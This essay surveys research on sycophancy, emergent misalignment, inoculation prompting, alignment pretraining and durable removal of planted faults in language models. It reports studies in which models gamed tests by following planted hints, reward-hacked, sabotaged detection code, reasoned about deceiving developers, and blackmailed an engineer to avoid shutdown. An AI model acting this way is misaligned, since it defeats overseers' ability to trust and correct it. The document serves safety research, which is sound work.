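Customers and voters have a stake in what a model tells them, which raters usually don't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

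The gains were modest, with the trained models winning up to about 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions, where 50% would be a tie. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for dishonest or harmful content, and found more of it after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The table shows results for the second training method.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
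|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, but the absolute increase was only about three posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate, which counts against their general claim that competing for approval erodes honesty. Still, dishonesty increased in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful and nobody rewarded lying as such. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A simulated shopper presumably liked the detail and couldn't check it.

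The audience was artificial, but real people partly agreed with it. In a test of the sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The model in this experiment competed only with itself, much as Emile competed only with his record from the year before. The training rewarded a message only if the audience preferred it to another the model had written. This resembles a family that cheers only for the winner, but it gave the model no reason to want a rival to do badly. If something like pride formed here, it was the wish for admiration rather than the wish to be above others.

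### How a narrow fault spreads

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it do others, so training it to flatter users even a little could have wider effects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and gives no warning. *Nature* published their results in January 2026. The model then answered some questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, telling users to electrocute themselves or arguing for wiping out humanity. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen to bring out such behaviour. The effect did not appear when the code in the training examples was equally insecure but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so that writing it did not suggest bad intentions.

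Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money. Reinforcement learning could cause the same problem. The reasoning model o3-mini also became more broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers, even though it was never shown an example of one.

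"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way brings out a character it already learned to imitate in pretraining. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers. This fits the idea that a language model picks up a range of other people's desires. If training rewards one thing a malicious person would do, it may make the rest of that person's behaviour more likely.

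**Spread from flattery.** In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy spreads in this way. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, one of which contained sycophantic answers, and tested them for eight kinds of fault, including deception, discrimination and hostility to human control. They scored how much worse each model became as a share of how much worse it could have become. For example, a model that deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards scores 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

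When Domingues and colleagues trained models on sycophantic answers, the models' average score was 0.33, not counting sycophancy itself. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed. This suggests that a developer who rewards flattery may get deception too. But the training examples were blatantly sycophantic, whereas raters may favour flattery only slightly, so the result doesn't show that the effects of ordinary approval training spread in the same way.

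The models' scores also differed greatly, averaging 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B across all 13 kinds of training. Ministral had also become less capable, which may explain some of its bad answers. The fine-tuning method may have modified too little of Qwen's unusual architecture to change the model much. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and training only once.

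**Spread from reward hacking.** In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how misconduct spreads under more realistic conditions. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. One trick was to make the program quit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

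Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to deceive its developers by appearing to share their values. Training on human preferences then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks. To use a term applied to people, approval had suppressed the misconduct where raters could see it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehavior.

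The researchers had taught the models how to cheat and chosen tasks that rewarded cheating, so these rates don't measure how often normal training goes wrong. Wang and colleagues got a milder result when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks. Their models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier work suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes most studies for using different data and training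 methods, and for treating each new case as a surprise instead of testing a common explanation. Domingues and colleagues found that training their open models on insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, led to no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, although it did increase discrimination.

### Does the model want approval?

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for how language models behave. A sycophant flatters people to gain something, and they argue that language models have no interests or social aims. They prefer to call a model complacent, meaning that it goes along with users because its training favoured agreement over correction. On this view, the model that OpenAI withdrew kept giving agreeable answers because thumbs-up ratings had made them more likely, not because it wanted approval.

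Germani and Spitale assume rather than show that models have no aims, but the evidence on flattery doesn't refute them. The formula in the worked example makes some answers more likely than others, and it can raise flattery from 50% to 88% without the model having a goal. Emergent misalignment is harder to describe as repetition of approved answers, since nobody had approved of robbing a bank. But it isn't evidence of a desire for approval either, because a model that wanted to please would probably not tell users to electrocute themselves. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the model is imitating a nasty character, seems better.

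Common tests of sycophancy can't settle the question. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish a model that tries to please from one whose answers are simply unstable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as sycophantic only if the user signals a belief or wish, the answer moves towards it, and the answer becomes less truthful or careful as a result. This avoids mistaking kindness for flattery, but a model that merely repeats what raters liked could meet all three conditions.

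If a developer corrects the scores so that flattery no longer rates well, a model that is only repeating what raters approved should gradually stop flattering. A model that seeks approval might instead look for something else that raters like and can't check.

To tell the two apart, researchers could change what earns approval. They could train an assistant on ratings that favour praise, then have it review short stories for a magazine where old files let it work out that its ratings now come from an editor who gives praise low marks. If it merely repeats what earned approval before, it should keep praising the stories, but if it seeks high ratings, it should become stern, even though it was never rewarded for sternness.

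That result alone wouldn't be conclusive, because the files might prompt the assistant to imitate a stern critic. A better test would offer a way to win approval that its training never included and that has nothing to do with reviewing well. For example, the assistant could choose which writers receive a feedback form. An approval-seeking system would send the form to the writers it had pleased. If the researchers sent the form to everyone, the system might hold back bad news until the ratings were in. The researchers would need to compare the assistant with a model that had the same pretraining but no rewards for approval, since either might copy tricks from ambitious people in the pretraining text. They should also tell both models, credibly, that nobody will rate some of the reviews. Habitual praise should continue in those reviews, while praise aimed at winning approval should become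 less common.

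## Keeping an unwanted trait out during training

Preventing a desire, such as an assistant's desire for approval, might be easier than removing it once researchers have found it. Developers have tried to keep unwanted traits out by choosing what a model reads, teaching it reasons as well as rules, and changing what it learns from bad examples. Most of the experiments concern conduct such as flattery, blackmail or dangerous advice rather than pride or greed. They are still relevant to prevention because we can ask whether each method stopped the trait from forming or only kept it from showing.

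### Choosing what the model reads

Pretraining text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that lie to people or seize power. A model playing an AI assistant may draw on them to predict what an assistant does. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a language model for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

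The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a filter replaced documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, with other text. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its training data. The fourth got the same amount of extra text about AI systems behaving well when a lot is at stake.

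The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals. The bad action always offers something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or a way to avoid being switched off, so choosing it is fairly close to the hoarding that Omohundro predicted.

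The extra documents described situations similar to about two-thirds of the scenarios, so the models might simply have learned the answers to those. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
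| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra examples of good behavior chose the bad action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So the earlier training still made a large difference after post-training.

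After post-training, the model trained on extra text about bad conduct chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, though more often than the model trained on good examples. This counts against the simple view that models copy whatever they are trained on. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target misconduct more easily when a model has seen a lot of text about it early on. That can't fully explain the results, because similar text did make models worse, even after post-training, when the researchers added it near the end of pretraining instead of throughout.

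Good examples also seem to protect a model better than ignorance does. The filtered model resembles Emile, whose tutor kept him away from rivals. It did much worse than the model with good examples, whose training data often described an AI system considering a tempting option and turning it down.

The method also works when started late. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread the examples throughout. This weakens Aydin and colleagues' case for teaching values from the beginning, but makes the method easier to try. The method lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

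These models were too weak for long tasks, so the study measured which of two actions they picked, not what they would do as agents. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning. In one important test, the good examples didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

Even harmless-looking training can weaken values that a model learned in pretraining. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers used late pretraining to teach a model compassion for animals, then fine-tuned it in different ways. Fine-tuning on code improved its moral reasoning, but fine-tuning on general helpfulness damaged it, most of all in English, the language of the fine-tuning examples. How long such values last may therefore depend on what the model is trained on next.

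### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Aristotle thought that a person could do the just thing without being just. Similarly, a model could learn to refuse in the situations its developers show it without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Anthropic tries to avoid this by training its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which explains why it wants them to behave in certain ways. The January 2026 version replaced a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks that models need to understand these reasons to use good judgement in new situations.

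In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, says that telling people things that are hard to hear shouldn't be harsh and is a way of showing care for them. A model that had learned only "don't flatter" might tell the man with the dull short story that it is dull and say nothing more, while one that had learned Askell's reason should suggest cuts.

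Anthropic has tested whether reasons work better than examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from an earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 and other models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

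The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant also explained why it resisted the temptation. Training on the best version of them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

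Both sets of examples closely resembled the test, so the model might have learned only how to handle that kind of dilemma. The researchers therefore wrote a third set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This set reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest set of temptation examples did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader test of conduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the temptation examples, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

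This is good evidence that what accompanies an example matters, but weaker evidence that the explanation itself caused the improvement, because the better examples differed in other ways too. For the advice conversations, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Leaving out this step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, but the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and add or remove only the reasons.

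Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, much as Tice and colleagues had done. The largest mixture worked best, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Some of the good conduct may still belong to a character the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. After learning about the constitution, models also answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think".

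Examples without reasons can sometimes teach a general lesson. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on how someone with a particular belief would react to events. Models that learned the reactions of someone who feels worthless became less likely to state a need of their own. When the models took on other roles, the belief kept 44–88% of its strength. Perhaps these examples taught more than examples of an assistant not blackmailing an engineer because one belief explained all the reactions, whereas an assistant could refrain from blackmail for many reasons, or none.

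Training a model to have a virtue can also give it a fault. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give bad advice. A developer who wants a kind assistant could get one that agrees with users about whatever is upsetting them.

### Asking for the trait

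Developers can't always find training examples that are free of the unwanted trait. The best story reviews they have might combine useful suggestions with flattery, and a model trained on them would learn both. Inoculation prompting is a way to teach the model to make useful suggestions without also teaching it to flatter. The developer includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "You flatter every writer", in the training examples and removes it when training ends.

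In simple cases, asking a model for an unwanted trait during training can keep the trait from appearing afterwards, perverse as that sounds. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits and carry them into conversations about other things. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals during training instead, it answered in Spanish with normal letters.

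The explanation they propose is that training changes a model less when an example surprises it less. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. (These numbers are invented.) In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number that sets the odds of Spanish, and each Spanish example pushes that number up in proportion to

1 − (the probability the model already gave to Spanish)

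The instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of its original strength. As in the rule for the girl's boasting, a smaller surprise produces a smaller change. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns them.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and measures it by how much the instruction raises an answer's log probability. In the example, the instruction raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.95, which removes ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.55, of the original surprise of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. Training has to account only for the small remainder.

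Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, an instruction with similar wording that didn't describe the fault failed to keep it out, so the instruction's meaning matters, not just its presence. In the other, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

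The researchers also tested the method on three sets of training examples that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated broad misalignment in all three cases, because the instruction already accounted for malice and the models didn't learn it. However, the models trained on insecure code still wrote it without being asked.

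The model in Anthropic's study of reward hacking still learned to cheat. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), telling it that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. Similarly, a girl who plays a braggart in a school play may learn her lines without becoming a braggart at home.

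### What inoculation leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait in response to some prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, and it behaved well when the instruction was removed. But when they began a conversation with "You are a direct, honest assistant", it gave some misaligned answers. The same words had no such effect on the original model.

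In one experiment, the researchers mixed 90 answers that match details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained on this mix gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in the format of the 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put it back, those seven gave the name almost every time. In some models, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the name back, apparently because it shares words with the original instruction.

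Mixing bad examples with plenty of good ones can hide a fault in the same way. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well, but when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

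The trait had formed in these models, but most tests contained nothing to trigger it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this interpretation. In tests of two behaviours, the prompts that best brought back an inoculated behaviour also put the model into an internal state closer to its state during training. The researchers conclude that inoculation changes what a model does by default, but that prompts can still bring the behaviour back.

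Anthropic's use of the method may leave less of the unwanted trait behind, because its models wrote their own training answers and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both help. When they restored the training instruction to a GPT-4.1 model that had learned to give false answers, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, compared with 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a different model, keeping the written reasoning in the examples helped reduce the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction, so those tests couldn't show how the models would behave if it were restored.

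Researchers have tried to make accidental triggers rarer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a mixture of other prompts, including some that give the opposite instruction, so that the model learns to behave well with those prompts too.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an invented word that no user would type. Late in pretraining, they trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly for research when this word appears, but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice with the word present. When the word was absent, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a comparison model that hadn't been trained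 on the documents. On tests of other misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%.

The trait still wasn't fully confined. Telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode", an ordinary phrase with a related meaning, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The same method didn't work reliably on a smaller model and worked only partly on a larger one. Training on more of the documents helped at first but eventually made the model worse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough repetition, the descriptions of bad conduct may outweigh the condition attached to them. They conclude that ordinary inoculation prompting, which is much simpler, does at least as well on most of their measures.

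### Changing the model's internal signals

Instructions aren't the only way to supply a trait during training. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. If h stands for the activations and v for that direction, with length one, two methods make opposite changes while the model trains:

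Preventative steering: h becomes h + cv

Concept ablation: h becomes h − (h·v)v

Preventative steering pushes the model towards flattery by a fixed amount during training. With the push, the model already gives flattering training examples a high probability, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The developer removes the push after training. Concept ablation deletes whatever part of the activations points towards flattery, so the model has to learn its task without using that concept. Researchers may delete several directions at once.

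In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with inoculation prompting and with their own new method, which uses adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. The researchers first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, then attach it and hold it fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed examples. The first adapter supplies the trait during this training, as the instruction does in inoculation prompting, and the researchers discard it afterwards.

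Researchers tested these methods in nine experiments with models from five families. In each, the training examples combined a wanted habit, such as answering in French, with an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy or hate speech. On average, adapters gave the best balance between keeping the habit and excluding the trait, followed by inoculation prompting and preventative steering, and then concept ablation. The results varied so much between experiments that the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain. The version that excluded the unwanted trait most strongly also lost more of the wanted habit, much as removing pride might weaken effort and kindness.

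Adapters have a clearer advantage when an instruction can't produce the trait. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model didn't know. Telling the model to use the cipher had no effect, so the instruction couldn't account for the cipher in the answers, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from beginning to learn it. With adapters, the model learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Adapters also worked better on hate speech, which the original model refused to produce when instructed.

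The simplest adapters left no new hidden triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompting left many. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. The difference is plausibly because an inoculated model keeps all the weights that learned the trait in response to the instruction, whereas much of what produces the trait here is in an adapter that the developer discards. More elaborate adapters kept more of the wanted habit but left some triggers.

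This is the closest any of these methods comes to prevention in the strict sense. But the result concerns habits in fairly small models, and nobody has yet shown that such a model wouldn't learn to flatter on its own if it had a reason to.

### Traits nobody foresaw

All the methods that supply or delete a trait need somebody to name it first. A developer can write an instruction, look for a direction or collect examples only for a trait they expect, such as flattery. Few people would have guessed that training a model to like bad recorder music could also make it malicious, so few would have thought to inoculate it against malice.

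A broad description can cover some faults that nobody anticipated. The same "malicious, evil" instruction worked for all three sets of examples that Tan and colleagues tried. In the experiment with the invented word, documents about deception or about helping criminals also reduced risky advice, which they hardly mentioned. But documents in which the word only made the model talk about baking helped a little too, so part of the benefit did not depend on anticipating the right fault.

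Small details of a method can also matter. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly if training teaches the model to predict the instruction as well as the assistant's answer. A developer could therefore lose a trait she wanted to keep without knowing why.

Pride would be harder to describe in an inoculation prompt than speaking Spanish. Suppose raters' approval is teaching an assistant to seek high ratings, and its developer inoculates it with the prompt "You flatter users". That prompt would account for the flattery in the training examples but not for withholding bad news until the ratings were in, so the assistant could still learn to do that. To inoculate against the desire itself, the developer would have to describe it, so she would need to suspect it before she had seen what it leads to.

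The main advantage of choosing good reading for a model and teaching it reasons is that both depend less on foresight, because they aim to give the model values that apply in situations nobody listed. Anthropic's results with the advice conversations suggest that this partly works, though Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations their tests missed.

### A reward that keeps favouring the trait

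A model that starts training with good values may lose them if the training rewards bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages it to.

In a hard test, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models directly for dangerous advice. Without protection, nearly all the models' answers became misaligned, including answers on unrelated subjects. Models that had read the broadest set of documents about the invented word gave almost no misaligned answers in any run when the word was absent. Narrower documents only slowed the spread of misalignment, and inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Even with the broadest set, the models still learned to give dangerous advice when the word was present.

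Confining a trait in this way works only if training differs from use. If a company keeps training its assistant on ratings from real customers, the assistant is rewarded in the same setting where it is supposed to behave well, so there is no separate context to confine the trait to.

Under the formula for training on approval, raters who prefer flattery can quickly undo the benefit of careful pretraining. Suppose pretraining reduces an assistant's flattery from 50% of its answers to 1%, which divides the odds by 99. With the same penalty weight as before, 0.1, a gap of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46, between the scores of flattering and honest answers would multiply the odds by 99, returning flattery to 50%. Raters produce that gap if they prefer the flattering answer 61% of the time. Doubling the penalty weight would raise the required preference to about 71%, but it would also weaken everything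 else the assistant learns from the reward.

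## Removing an unwanted trait after it has formed

Suppose a developer finds that her company's assistant flatters writers. She fine-tunes it on honest reviews and the flattery stops. The training may have removed the trait or only suppressed it, and she can't tell which by testing the assistant right away. She can find out by training it on something else and checking whether the flattery returns. This is faster than finding out whether a person has changed. If a girl stopped boasting while her school offered a prize for modesty, and the school then dropped the prize, people would have to wait to see whether she started again.

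*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting faults that the researchers had planted in models. They judged each method by how much it reduced the fault at first, how well the improvement survived further training, and how much general ability the model kept.

### Two planted faults

Their first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when it gets a hint. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 2,000 exam questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer as (E). Another looked like part of the exam's grading program. In the training answers, the assistant notices the hint partway through its reasoning, decides to follow it, carries on as if it were solving the problem, and then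 gives the wrong answer. After this training, the model switched to the hinted answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint.

They made the second organism by training the same model on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. It misbehaves without any particular cue. For example, when a user says he is bored, it may suggest expired medicines. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated 29.5% of the organism's answers to open-ended questions as misaligned.

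The two faults call for different corrections. A developer who knows the cue can write examples in which the assistant sees it and answers honestly anyway. The second organism has no such cue, so He and colleagues used 500 general examples of safe and helpful advice, such as how to report tax fraud.

### Stopping the cheating

To correct the cheating, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 new questions with cues, each followed by honest reasoning and the right answer. Cheating fell from 70.3% to 5.9%. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reduced it to 6.6% by rewarding right answers and penalising planted ones. Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), reduced it to 2.0% and did not lower the model's accuracy on questions without cues.

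GPT-OSS-20B followed the cue 26.1% of the time before researchers trained it to cheat, so all three methods removed more cheating than the training had added.

Another method, gradient ascent, shows why removal methods should also be judged by how much ability the model keeps. It runs training backwards on the cheating answers, which makes them less likely. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that the researchers had also taught to cheat, it cut cheating to 0.6%, the lowest figure of all. But the model stopped picking the planted answer largely because it no longer gave sensible answers, and it got only 0.7% of the questions with cues right.

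### Why a correction can be shallow

He and colleagues build on earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. An assistant trained this shallowly against flattery might start its reviews soberly, but if a review began "What a gem", it would go on gushing as before, because the training had hardly affected what it writes after the opening. Later training might then bring back the whole behaviour by making the old openings more likely again. Penalising only the visible signs of a trait can also teach a model to hide it.

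Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble correcting what comes after a bad opening, because a partly corrected model seldom produces one. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, none is better or worse than average, so the model learns nothing from them.

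Suppose the model now cheats 2% of the time (the numbers here are invented). Only about 8% of groups of four answers will include both honest and cheating ones, so the model learns nothing from most groups. Now suppose the model has to continue an answer that has already begun to follow the hint, and it goes on to cheat half the time. About 88% of groups will then be mixed, so the model can learn the difference between continuing to cheat and stopping from most of them.

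PEARL supplies these bad beginnings. Before the correction starts, the researchers collect answers in which the model misbehaves. They cut each answer off at a random point and have the model finish it. They reward only the part the model adds, so training doesn't reinforce the bad beginning. Each round also includes answers that the model writes from scratch.

Training a model on bad beginnings doesn't seem to be enough to make a correction last. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the same kind of cut-off answers, each followed by a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer. This correction lasted no longer against further examples of cheating than ordinary fine-tuning did, which suggests that it helps if the model has to produce the recovery itself.

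### What came back

To test how long each correction lasted, He and colleagues trained one copy of the corrected model on 6,000 reasoning examples that had nothing to do with hints, and another on 2,000 examples of the original cheating. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B then cheated.

| Method of correction | Straight after correction | After unrelated reasoning | After examples of cheating |
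|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The reasoning examples are the better test of whether a trait was only hidden, not removed, because they taught the model nothing about cheating. Cheating still roughly doubled under all three methods, so some of the tendency must have survived the correction. The surviving tendency may have been the original model's habit of trusting hints rather than the planted trait.

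The rise after examples of cheating is harder to interpret, since an honest model would also learn to cheat from them. To tell a relapse from fresh learning, we need to know how quickly a model without the fault would pick it up. He and colleagues measured this for the second fault. They trained the corrected models on more insecure code and did the same with the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

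| Starting model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The corrected models became misaligned more slowly than the original. If the corrections had only hidden the fault, the corrected models should have become misaligned faster. This is fairly good evidence that the corrections did more than hide the fault, but it doesn't prove that they removed it. The safety examples could have strengthened good conduct enough to outweigh a fault that was still there.

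The researchers also tried inoculation prompting while first training a model on the insecure code. At first, 3.4% of that model's answers were misaligned, but this rose to 16.2% after 18,000 further training examples without the inoculation prompt. In this test, prevention lasted no better than fine-tuning the model afterwards.

Unrelated reasoning examples didn't bring the second fault back, and misaligned answers in the fine-tuned model fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. Whether a correction lasts therefore depends on the fault as well as the method.

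PEARL outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning partly because it can sample up to three times as many answers. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of samples and skipped the short initial round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning allowed 1.5% misaligned answers after 18,000 examples of insecure code, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. GPT-4o-mini both provided PEARL's rewards and judged the results, so the model could have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. But the model corrected by PEARL also had the fewest misaligned answers according to three other judges.

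Plain fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL in one setting. When He et al. retrained the corrected Qwen3-4B models on 500 examples of cheating, both cheated about 7.5% of the time. After 2,000 examples, the fine-tuned model cheated less, even though the PEARL model had cheated less before the retraining. The researchers think fine-tuning did well because its examples dealt directly with the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning used the same kind of examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL lasted longer. Developers would have to test durability on their own models.

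### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to remove than one that ordinary training produced. The researchers know what they planted, can bring it out at will, and have a judge that recognises it. PEARL depends on all three, and it can train recovery only from the kinds of misconduct that the organism shows. If an assistant wanted approval, it might flatter one user and withhold bad news from another. A developer who collected only examples of flattery would train it to recover only from flattery.

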